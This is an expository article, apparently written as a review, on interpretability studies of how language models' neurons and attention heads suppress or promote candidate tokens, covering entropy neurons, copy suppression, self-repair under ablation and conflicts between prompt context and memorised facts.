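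The test covers only ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and the other 4,086 could together add or subtract a good deal. The scores are also measured from zero rather than from the vocabulary average, so a token that gains 0.1 still falls relative to most other tokens if the same neurons add more to them. The pattern changed at the end of the network, where some of the largest contributions to the leading token were strongly negative.

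### Neurons that mainly raise or mainly lower tokens

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found many neurons that make such late negative contributions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then examined how the scores were distributed. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small set of related tokens and leave the rest almost unchanged. One such neuron raises the years 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a small set of related tokens, such as those that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering all others.

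In five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network. Suppression neurons suddenly became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended the earlier conclusion to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress candidates.

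Neurons that suppress years were active far more often when the next token was a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct for other neurons that promote years too strongly. So a component that makes a large negative contribution to Chicago may be reducing a lead that earlier layers made too large, rather than responding to evidence against Chicago.

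These results from 2022 and 2024 come from models whose neurons have a simpler form than those in most newer ones. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated neurons, which compute their weight as a product of two readings of the state:

m = Swish(g · x) · (r · x)

Here x is the normalised state, g and r are the neuron's two input vectors, and the Swish function stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and rises almost in a straight line for positive ones. Since r · x can be negative, the same neuron can add its output vector on one prompt and subtract it on another. In these models, safely labelling a neuron "suppressing" therefore requires checking the sign of m on the prompt as well as the output vector.

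*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the direction each gated neuron detects with the direction it writes, in twelve models including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the early and middle layers of all twelve, neurons tend to strengthen what they detect, while in later layers they tend more towards removing it. This resembles the shift to suppression in GPT-2's late layers, but the paper's comparison doesn't involve the unembedding, so the directions that late neurons remove may not be those of candidate tokens.

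Suppression may also be harder to recognise than promotion. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) split feed-forward outputs into learned directions using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find more interpretable units than single neurons. The tokens whose scores these directions raised the most fitted the negated concept, but the tokens whose scores they lowered the most were largely uninterpretable. The tokens lowered by attention outputs in the middle layers were sometimes easier to interpret. When the prompt negated "Europe", these outputs lowered the scores of "Europeans", "european" and "europe". A method that looks for readable word lists would therefore find more promotion than suppression even if both were equally common.

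Removing components avoids the problem of reading word lists. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) zeroed the attention and feed-forward parts of Gemma 4 26B one layer at a time while the model was stuck repeating itself. Removing the feed-forward part of layer 26 raised the repeated token's probability by 0.14, so that part had been lowering it. Removing the feed-forward parts of layers 28 and 29 lowered the probability considerably. In this model, at least for repetition, suppression is strongest shortly before the end, and the last layers raise the token's probability again.

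### Neurons that change confidence but not the order

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has an unusually large output vector, yet it adds almost nothing to any token's logit. Training penalises large weights, so the vector should have shrunk if it were useless. When Gurnee and colleagues artificially raised the neuron's activation, σ rose sharply and the probabilities became more even, but the correct token's rank hardly changed. They call it an entropy neuron because entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

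*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. The state of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding almost ignores about a dozen directions in it. Entropy neurons write mostly into these directions. This makes the state larger, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger σ and shrinks the gaps between the logits.

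In the Illinois model, the final logits are 6.0 for Springfield and 4.5 for Chicago. If an entropy neuron makes σ 1.5 times as large, the logits become 4.0 and 3.0. The log-odds drop from 1.5 to 1.0 and Springfield's share drops from 0.82 to 0.73, but Springfield still ranks above Chicago. Direct logit attribution would give this neuron a contribution of about zero to both cities.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing neurons' activations with their averages, once with σ free to change and once with σ held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the effect was about the same in both cases. For some of the six entropy neurons, the effect with σ fixed was only a small fraction of the effect with σ free. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 medium that has no variable divisor. In that model, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages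 no longer affected the loss.

The entropy neurons seem to protect against confident mistakes. When GPT-2 small processed the same 100 tokens twice in a row, its predictions became very confident the second time. Stopping one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its first-time average made those predictions even more confident, reducing their entropy by up to another 70%.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. These neurons can change the order of the candidates. Such a neuron shifts the log-odds of "the" over "Springfield" a lot, but barely affects the log-odds between two city names that are about equally common.

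Earlier work found entropy neurons in models up to LLaMA2 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for them in newer base models and in versions of those models trained further to follow instructions. The two versions mostly had the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so these neurons probably don't explain why the two differ in confidence. But the study selected ten neurons per model by the size and direction of their output vectors, a method that returns ten neurons whether or not they regulate confidence.

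### The last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small

Balogh analysed all 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small and gave 27 of them named roles. Five "Core" neurons promote common words and punctuation such as "the", "in" and the comma. Ten "Differentiators", according to Balogh, lower the scores of wrong candidates or repair word fragments. Five "Specialists" respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks. The other seven, the "consensus" neurons, are active on most tokens, and the number active at once indicates how predictable the context is.

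This number also predicts how the layer changes an existing prediction. At 204,800 positions, Balogh compared the probability of the actual next token before and after the layer's feed-forward part.

| Consensus neurons active | Positions | Average change in the correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

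When five or more of the seven are active, as they are at 89% of positions, the layer lowers the correct token's probability on average. Balogh calls this harmful and suggests skipping the layer where all seven are active. But even there, the layer moved the correct token into first place at 7,674 positions and out of it at only 3,530. The layer could produce more correct top predictions while lowering the correct token's average probability if it also reduces the model's confidence.

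Two of the Core neurons and two of the Differentiators are among the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. Balogh describes those two Differentiators as a "suppression pair". Since their output lies mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, they probably narrow the gaps between all candidates more than they lower particular wrong ones. Lower confidence somewhat reduces the probability of correct predictions but avoids large losses on wrong ones, and average probability gives these losses little weight. Balogh didn't measure how skipping the layer at those positions would affect perplexity, which would show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

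The size of a neuron group's output is a poor guide to the group's importance. The Core neurons supply 54% of the output's size at positions where this group is strongly active, but zeroing them raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Zeroing the Differentiators, which supply 23%, raised it by 1.3%.

For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model already favours "moon" before this layer's feed-forward part. When Balogh added the groups of neurons one after another, the Core neurons moved the prediction towards "the", and the remaining neurons moved it back to "moon". Ten of the twelve prompts showed this pattern. But the model adds all the groups at once, so the temporary shift towards "the" comes from the order in which Balogh added them and never occurs in a real run.

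Balogh doesn't report how either logit changes on the prompt where "moon" overtakes "planet" at the feed-forward part of layer 10, so "moon" may have risen or "planet" may have fallen. The 27 named neurons can't explain the change, because they are all in layer 11. Multiplying each layer-10 neuron's output by u(moon) − u(planet), and then by u(moon) and u(planet) separately, would show which neurons moved the log-odds and whether they did so by promoting one word or suppressing the other.

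The last layer doesn't seem to retrieve capitals. Balogh decoded the contributions of the layer's roughly 3,040 unnamed neurons on their own, using 160 factual prompts. The right answer ranked in the top ten for 18 prompts, but for none of the 15 about capitals.

### When a later component erases an earlier contribution

Direct logit attribution credits a component with everything it wrote, even if a later component removes it. Suppose one head adds 1.7 to Chicago's logit at layer 1 and another subtracts 1.7 at layer 4. The list of contributions then shows one head strongly promoting Chicago and another strongly suppressing it, although the two contributions cancel.

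*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through the next layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then write roughly its opposite, which typically removes about 91% of it. To confirm that these six heads react to the vector, Janiak and colleagues removed the first-layer head's output from the values that they copy. After the third layer's attention, 91% of the vector remained, compared with 12% in a normal run.

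They also built prompts on which the attribution is misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly ranks "bottom" above "top", and direct logit attribution attributes a substantial share of that difference to the first-layer head. But when they fed that head 300 different unrelated texts, its attribution stayed the same. The head favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the prompt is about, so it can't be using the prompt to get the answer. The contributions of four other highly rated heads changed strongly under the same test, as expected if those heads use the prompt.

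This evidence comes from one head in one very small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. But it does mean that layer 4's 1.7-point reduction of Chicago's score could come from using information about Illinois or from removing something an earlier head wrote on every prompt.

### Indirect effects and what ablation adds

Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium that makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the first token of the text. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the head then copies less from the other tokens. It usually copies very little from the first token; for the median head, the amount is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens. The neuron in effect switches the head off. If that head were the one bringing "Illinois" to the last position, the neuron could prevent "Springfield" from winning even if it contributed nothing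 directly to Springfield's score.

Ablating a component also captures its effects through later layers, which equal the total change in log-odds minus the component's direct effect. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), zeroing neurons that recur across separately trained models changed the predictions strongly, especially for neurons in early layers, which have the most layers after them to act through.

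Ablation can show the opposite of what an attribution method suggests. Balogh used integrated gradients, which scores neurons by how sensitive the answer's probability is to them, to find the 20 neurons in the last layer that seemed most responsible for each of 20 facts. Zeroing them *raised* the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average, so the neurons had a large influence on the answer but were lowering its probability.

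Ablation can also be misleading, because later components may compensate for the one removed. If a late neuron lowers the logit of whichever token leads, removing an early component that promotes Chicago also weakens the neuron's push against Chicago. Chicago's final logit then falls by less than the early component contributed, which understates that component's importance. Holding the later components at their original outputs during the ablation recovers the early component's full direct effect.

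Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching. For the Illinois prompt, one could replace a component's output with its output from a run on "The capital of Texas is". If Springfield's lead over Chicago stays the same, the component wasn't supplying information about the state, even if its attribution is large.

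## Attention heads that suppress a predicted word

In the invented layer 4, head 1 lowered Chicago's logit by 1.9 and left Springfield's almost unchanged. Some heads in real models work similarly. The best understood is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which is head 7 of layer 10, the second-to-last of 12 layers (heads and layers are counted from zero). In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced most of this head's effect on ordinary text to one mechanism, which they call copy suppression. The head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text.

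### Three steps after "All's fair in love and"

After "and" in the proverb "All's fair in love and war", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again instead of "war". At the position of "and", L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love". If that logit was 1.0 above the logit of "war" and the head lowers it by 1.5, "war" now leads by 0.5, although no component has raised the logit of "war".

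Copy suppression can only lower the scores of words that already appear in the text. It can't explain why Chicago falls after "The capital of Illinois is", because that prompt doesn't mention Chicago. It could explain a fall after "Chicago is the largest city in Illinois, but the capital is".

Web text has many such cases. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head makes a third "Adobe" less likely and so makes "passwords" more likely. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the same word was among the ten leading candidates before the head, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens it lowered most.

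### Testing the head on the whole vocabulary

One set of a head's weights determines where it attends, and another determines what it then adds. Researchers can therefore test each set on every token in the vocabulary without choosing prompts.

To study the output weights, McDougall and colleagues assumed that the head attends to a single token and calculated the change in every logit. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Chance would give 0.02%, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "their". The head therefore does not suppress only names, or work only on the prompts of earlier studies.

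The head also suppresses related forms of the token it attends to. When it attended strongly to a token in web text, that token was among the ten most suppressed, but not the most suppressed, 42% of the time. In 90% of those cases, the head suppressed a variant of the token more, as it does with "prison" when "prisons" is in the text. Tracking only one spelling across the layers can therefore miss part of the suppression.

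The attention test used a token's unembedding column to represent a state that predicts that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the head attended most strongly to the same token. A head that simply attends to earlier copies of the *current* token might also score well, because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the predicted token's column with an early representation of the current token. The match became much weaker, which indicates that the head responds to the token the model is predicting rather than the current token.

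Real states contain much more than one predicted word, so the researchers also tested the mechanism on ordinary text. From each attended position, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the attended token. They kept it only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. With D for the average KL divergence from the model's normal output,

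share of effect preserved = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's whole direct effect removed)

Restricting both the output and the attended tokens preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, so copy suppression is the head's main function. Restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, and restricting only the attended tokens preserved 95.2%. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes besides lowering the attended word's score.

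For comparison, the same kind of restriction preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though none reached L10H7's 76.9%. The test keeps the head's actual attention weights, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head attends in a given context. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the directions of the predicted words, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related words and a fitted correction for each token raised this to 61%.

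### Why the head seemed to oppose the right answer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first drew attention to L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small that appeared to make the model worse at its task. The paper studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. The model still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads limit the loss when the model is wrong.

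Copy suppression explains why the two negative heads oppose the right answer in this task, which is always a word copied from the text. To check that the name movers trigger the suppression, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts about three unrelated people. L10H7's attention to "Mary" then exceeded its attention to "John" by only 0.08, and for L11H10 the difference was below 0.001.

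On ordinary text, copying is often wrong. Suppose that in some contexts the earlier layers give a copied word a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1, but the copied word is right just 60% of the time. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word, is 0.11 when copying is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, or 0.98 on average. If a head subtracts 1.8 from the copied word's logit, the word's probability falls to 0.6. The losses become 0.51 and 0.92, with an average of 0.67. The head therefore reduces the average loss by about a third, even though it increases the loss in the 60% of cases where copying is right.

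Measurements on GPT-2 small are consistent with this. Most heads make the model more confident, but L10H7 spreads the probabilities out and reduces overconfidence more than any other head. (According to one sentence in the paper, the model becomes *under*confident without L10H7, but this contradicts the paper's plot and is probably a mistake.) L10H7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, so its benefit appears only in the average.

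Better calibration may be a side effect of these heads rather than the reason training produces them. McDougall and colleagues also consider the possibilities that the heads form to correct naive copying by earlier layers, or to cancel a tendency to repeat the current token that arises when embedding and unembedding share a matrix. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because they also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

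A suppressing head can also help on the same naming task, if it lowers the wrong name rather than the right one. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a negative head in GPT-2 medium directly lowers the score of the repeated name, "John" in this example, without hindering the heads that promote "Mary".

### Self-repair: when removing a promoter also removes the suppression

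Later components can compensate for an ablated one, an effect researchers call self-repair. If one head adds 1.0 to a word's logit and a copy suppressor then subtracts 0.7, removing the first head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the suppressor then subtracts nothing. Self-repair is large in the naming task, where Wang and colleagues reported that removing the name movers reduced the right name's lead by only about 5%.

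To find the sources of this compensation, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the log-odds changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which do the opposite of copy suppression. They attend less to a name when the name movers predict it and raise its logit when they do attend to it, so they take over the copying once the name movers are gone.

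Removing one head at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each alone. That ranking placed a known backup head above another head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it recalled facts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted token, and late feed-forward layers that had been lowering that token lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained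 without dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suggested teaches models to do this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Later components compensated for the loss by an amount that varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. The paper identifies two causes of this compensation besides attention heads. One is the drop in the normalisation divisor, which restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, although this estimate is crude because it counts negative values as zero. The other is a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer, which stop lowering the score of the token that the head had promoted. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons restored at least 10% of one head's effect in over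 40% of the cases tested.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is none and −1 is the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer. They propose that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

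contribution = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ already opposes the signal in the intact model, so deleting the signal only removes that opposition. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, mostly single neurons and similar small units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's naming task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes.

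The same formula covers two kinds of head that McDougall and colleagues distinguish. With own = 0 and γ = −0.7, a head subtracts 0.7 normally and nothing once the signal is gone, like a copy suppressor. With own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, it contributes nothing normally and 0.5 once the signal is gone, like a backup head. The straight line usefully describes how both respond, but it doesn't show that they respond through the same mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their output weights strongly affect words such as "true" and "false", so the share with negative slopes may differ among other components.

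A more direct way to separate the causes is to add them up. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a different group from the Gupta and colleagues who studied early common words, split the result of an ablation on the naming task into four parts:

lead lost = contribution removed − suppression released − backup − normalisation

Removing the ten heads that most promote the right name in GPT-2 XL caused the rest of the model to restore 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and 0.14 from normalisation. Excluding normalisation, released suppression accounts for 39% of the repair, the same share as in GPT-2 small. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since the two studies removed different numbers of heads, but copy suppression is a substantial part of self-repair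 in both models.

### Copying develops before suppression

The two mechanisms don't develop together. In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin tracked performance on the naming task through the training of three Pythia models. For a period early in training, the models ranked the repeated name above the correct one on most prompts. Their lowest accuracy was 29% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Meanwhile, the 160-million-parameter model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text. Nine further training runs of that model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed the same dip in accuracy.

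These figures compare only the two names. At the low point, the smallest model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. Some other token ranked first on nearly 99% of prompts.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose output favoured the repeated name, then replaced that output with its average over prompts without a repeated name. This raised the log-odds of the right name in all three models, by 0.29 to 0.80. A second test showed that these heads copy a particular name. When the researchers swapped in a different name in the information the heads read at the repeated name's first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name.

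The head that ends up suppressing the repeated name was almost inactive at this point. In the smallest model, it gave the second mention of that name 0.9% of its attention at the low point, 85% a thousand training steps later and 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin then copied only the head's final weights into the model from the low point.

| Pythia model | Accuracy at the low point | Accuracy with the trained head | Log-odds: before → after | Share of the gap to the final log-odds closed |
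|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.32 | 0.69 | −0.75 → +0.85 | 35% |
| 410M | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.70 → +1.88 | 68% |
| 1B | 0.36 | 0.81 | −0.54 → +0.98 | 40.5% |

One head is enough to make the right name win on most prompts, but not by as much as in the final model. The final model also does not depend on this head alone, since accuracy stayed between 78% and 99% when the researchers replaced the head's output with an average.

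These Pythia heads may not be copy suppressors like L10H7. Dahiya and Blondin chose them for their effect on the naming task, and the heads attend to the wrong name, while L10H7 attends to the right one. Both attention patterns would fit the same mechanism if the wrong name were still the main copied candidate at the layer where the Pythia heads act. Decoding the state just before each head would show whether the wrong name is still the main candidate there.

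The order supports the idea that suppression forms to correct naive copying, because there is little to suppress until copying exists. But the order could also come from the training data, so a better test would be to change how copying develops during training and then measure suppression. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that copy suppression heads emerge after similar amounts of training text in Pythia models of different sizes, so the timing doesn't seem to depend much on model size.

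Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, two separately trained GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B. In these models, disrupting the information about the repeated name helped the right answer early in training and hurt it at the end. The evidence that particular heads copy first and others suppress later is strongest for the three models in the table.

### Copy suppression in larger and newer models

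Suppression seems to matter less in larger models, at least for names. Gupta and colleagues ran the weight tests on six Pythia models and measured how much the two highest-scoring heads in each normally lower the right name's lead. The two heads lowered the lead by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the final lead, in the 410-million-parameter model, and by 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12-billion-parameter model.

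Part of this decline could come from counting only two heads at every size, since larger models have more heads that could share the suppression. But the trajectories also suggest a decline with size. Under the logit lens, the right name's average lead in the four smaller models rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the last layer. During training, the strength of suppression broadly followed the size of this overshoot, as expected if suppression corrects it. A late drop in the top prediction's lead can therefore be a correction of excessive copying, without any rival gaining support.

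The decline also affects self-repair. Gupta and colleagues removed roughly equal contributions from heads that promote the right name, then repeated the test while holding other heads at their normal output so that those heads couldn't compensate.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Lead lost | Lead lost, backup heads held fixed | Lead lost, backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
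| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model compensated fully for the removed contribution, and its lead grew slightly. It lost most of that contribution only when its suppressing heads couldn't respond either. The largest model lost about two thirds of the removed contribution even with every head free to respond. Ablation therefore understates a promoting head's importance much more in a small model than in a large one, which makes ablation results hard to compare across model sizes.

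The evidence is thinner for newer models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined a head in Gemma 3 12B. When a prompt is negated, the head's output shifts towards lowering the original answer, such as "Red". Undoing only the part of this shift that came from the answer's own tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 and lowered the alternative's by 0.028. The head thus lowers a word it attends to, as in the last step of copy suppression. The experiment doesn't show whether it does so because earlier layers predict the word or because the prompt contains a negation.

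Heads that pass the weight tests exist in models of up to at least 12 billion parameters, but the evidence for the full account, from what triggers suppression to how it affects ordinary text, comes only from L10H7. To test whether this account applies to another head, one could remove the components that promote a word and check whether the head attends less to that word. A head that still suppresses the word after this removal needs a different explanation, even if it takes part in a contest between the prompt and the model's memory.

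## When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

GPT-2 small has learned in training to complete "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple". Researchers can make "Google" compete with "Apple" by putting a false statement first: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from this prompt, but copy suppression can then lower the score of "Google".

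The correct answer depends on the purpose. "Redefine" could be an instruction to accept the new statement, and a model that answers from a supplied document should usually follow the document. Calling "Apple" the fact and "Google" the prompt's answer is therefore clearer than calling either one wrong.

### How the prompt's answer wins in GPT-2 small

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false alternatives, and followed both answers with the logit lens. The prompt's answer beat the fact on 96% of them. (One sentence in the paper names the fact as the dominant token in 96% of the examples, but the paper's other results contradict it.)

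At the last position, the average logits of the prompt's answer and the learned fact both rise throughout the 12 layers, from below 1 to about 15. They stay close together until about the fifth layer. After that, the prompt's answer has the higher logit, and the gap keeps growing.

Attention contributes more to the lead of the prompt's answer than the feed-forward layers do. In their replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues found that the attention parts of layers 7 and 9 each add about 1.3 to the lead, while no feed-forward part adds more than about 0.7. Layers 0 to 4 add almost nothing. Attention's larger share makes sense because the model has to copy "Google" from an earlier position. The attention part of the final layer reduces the lead by about 0.8.

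### Heads that help the fact by lowering its rival

A few heads supply most of the lead. Two account for 75% of layer 7's attention contribution, and another two for 65% of layer 9's. L10H7 and L11H10, which also lower "Mary" in the naming task, supply almost 70% of everything that heads contribute against the prompt's answer.

Ortu and colleagues found that these heads attend mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the model. They raise the logit of "Apple" by less than the average for their layers, so they help the fact almost entirely by suppressing "Google".

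Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so in the unmodified model the suppression changes the top prediction on only about 350 of the 10,000 prompts. On nearly all the others, it reduces the other answer's lead over the factual one but doesn't eliminate it.

Strengthening the heads has a much larger effect. In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention from the last position to "Google" by five, changing two of 33,264 attention values. The fact then won on about 50% of prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, where the fact normally wins on 30%, the same change to three heads also raised its share to about 50%. The edit leaves the other attention weights unchanged, so the weights add up to more than one. This never happens in a normal run, so the result shows what the heads could do at a strength the model doesn't use.

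Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, multiplied the attention in these heads of GPT-2 small by different amounts. Doubling it gave 1,377 factual answers out of 10,000, multiplying it by five gave 5,032, and multiplying it by ten gave 5,274. Multiplying it by a hundred gave only 70, because the model mostly produced other words. When they applied the same multipliers to random heads in the same layers, the prompt's answer stayed ahead on most prompts up to a multiplier of ten, so the effect depends on these particular heads.

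Models also give the factual answer more often when the two answers are similar in meaning. Ortu and colleagues sorted the prompts by how similar the two words were, and Pythia-6.9B gave the factual answer almost 45% of the time in the most similar tenth. One possible reason is that similar words have similar unembedding columns. Copying "Google" would then also raise the score of "Apple" a little, keeping the lead of "Google" small enough for other components to reverse.

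### Warsaw against London

A year earlier, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) had studied the same kind of conflict using capital cities. In each prompt, they gave a country the wrong capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They paired every country with every other country's capital, which produced 62,992 prompts. They also counted how often each name occurs in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models.

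Models gave the memorised capital more often for countries that are common in the training text. They adopted a common city from the prompt, such as Beijing, less often than a rare one, such as Palikir. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave the memorised capital more often. This shift began with the most common countries and extended to rarer ones as model size increased.

Yu and colleagues then looked for heads whose output favours one city over the other, and in Pythia-1.4B they found one in layer 15 that favours the memorised capital. Multiplying its values by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The negative multiplier makes the head subtract what it would normally add, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising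 memorised answers only to about 50%.

This head seems specific to geography. Its output weights decode mostly into geographical words, and the same scaling failed on CounterFact, where it made both kinds of answer rarer and invalid answers more common. It is unclear whether the head raises the logit for Warsaw or lowers the one for London, because Yu and colleagues selected it by the difference between the two, and its geographical output weights are consistent with either.

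### When the fact is also in the prompt

Both 2025 re-examinations found that the prompts of Ortu and colleagues often contain the true answer as well as the false one. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts are about who makes a vehicle or computer product, such as the "Honda Aviator" or the "Nintendo DS Lite". Campregher and colleagues found the true answer in the subject's name in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts and 29% of the Pythia prompts. In these cases the model can copy either answer from the prompt, so the competition between them doesn't show much about memory.

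With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the fact on 71% of the prompts that contained it but on only 23% of the rest, so the 50% figure depends on how many prompts contained the fact. On 45% of the prompts without the fact, the model gave neither the fact nor the copied answer. Lowering "Google" therefore helps "Nintendo" most when the prompt contains "Nintendo" for the model to copy. In Pythia-6.9B the difference was much smaller, and the share of factual answers on prompts without the fact rose from about 30% to 40%. The larger model apparently recalls the fact more often but ranks it below the copied answer.

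The leak also undermines another of the original findings, that early layers hold the fact at the subject's position. Dotsinski and colleagues found no such concentration for "Arts and Entertainment" prompts, which rarely contain the fact. For many product names, the lens was probably just detecting a word already in the prompt.

The data had a second problem. Ortu and colleagues intended to keep only prompts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the fact first on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. If the model doesn't know the fact, the prompt doesn't really test competition between the fact and the false statement. The main results held after correct filtering. The fact won on 5% of prompts normally and on 46% with the two heads strengthened.

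### Do the heads suppress false statements or any copying?

The experiments so far fit two explanations. The heads could lower "Google" because they detect that it is false. They could also lower any word the model is about to copy, as McDougall and colleagues describe for L10H7, and help the fact only because the copied word is false. Both explanations predict the same results when every prompt contains a false statement.

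To separate these two explanations, Campregher and colleagues put a true statement in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". They again strengthened the heads' attention to the stated answer. The model should keep answering "Apple" if the heads suppress only false statements, but give that answer less often if they suppress copying in general.

In GPT-2 small, multiplying the attention by five reduced correct answers to below 90%, and multiplying it by ten reduced them to below 70%. In Pythia-6.9B, multiplying it by ten also reduced correct answers to below 70%, and the model mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. Because the edit multiplies existing attention, it would have had almost nothing to amplify in heads that ignored true statements.

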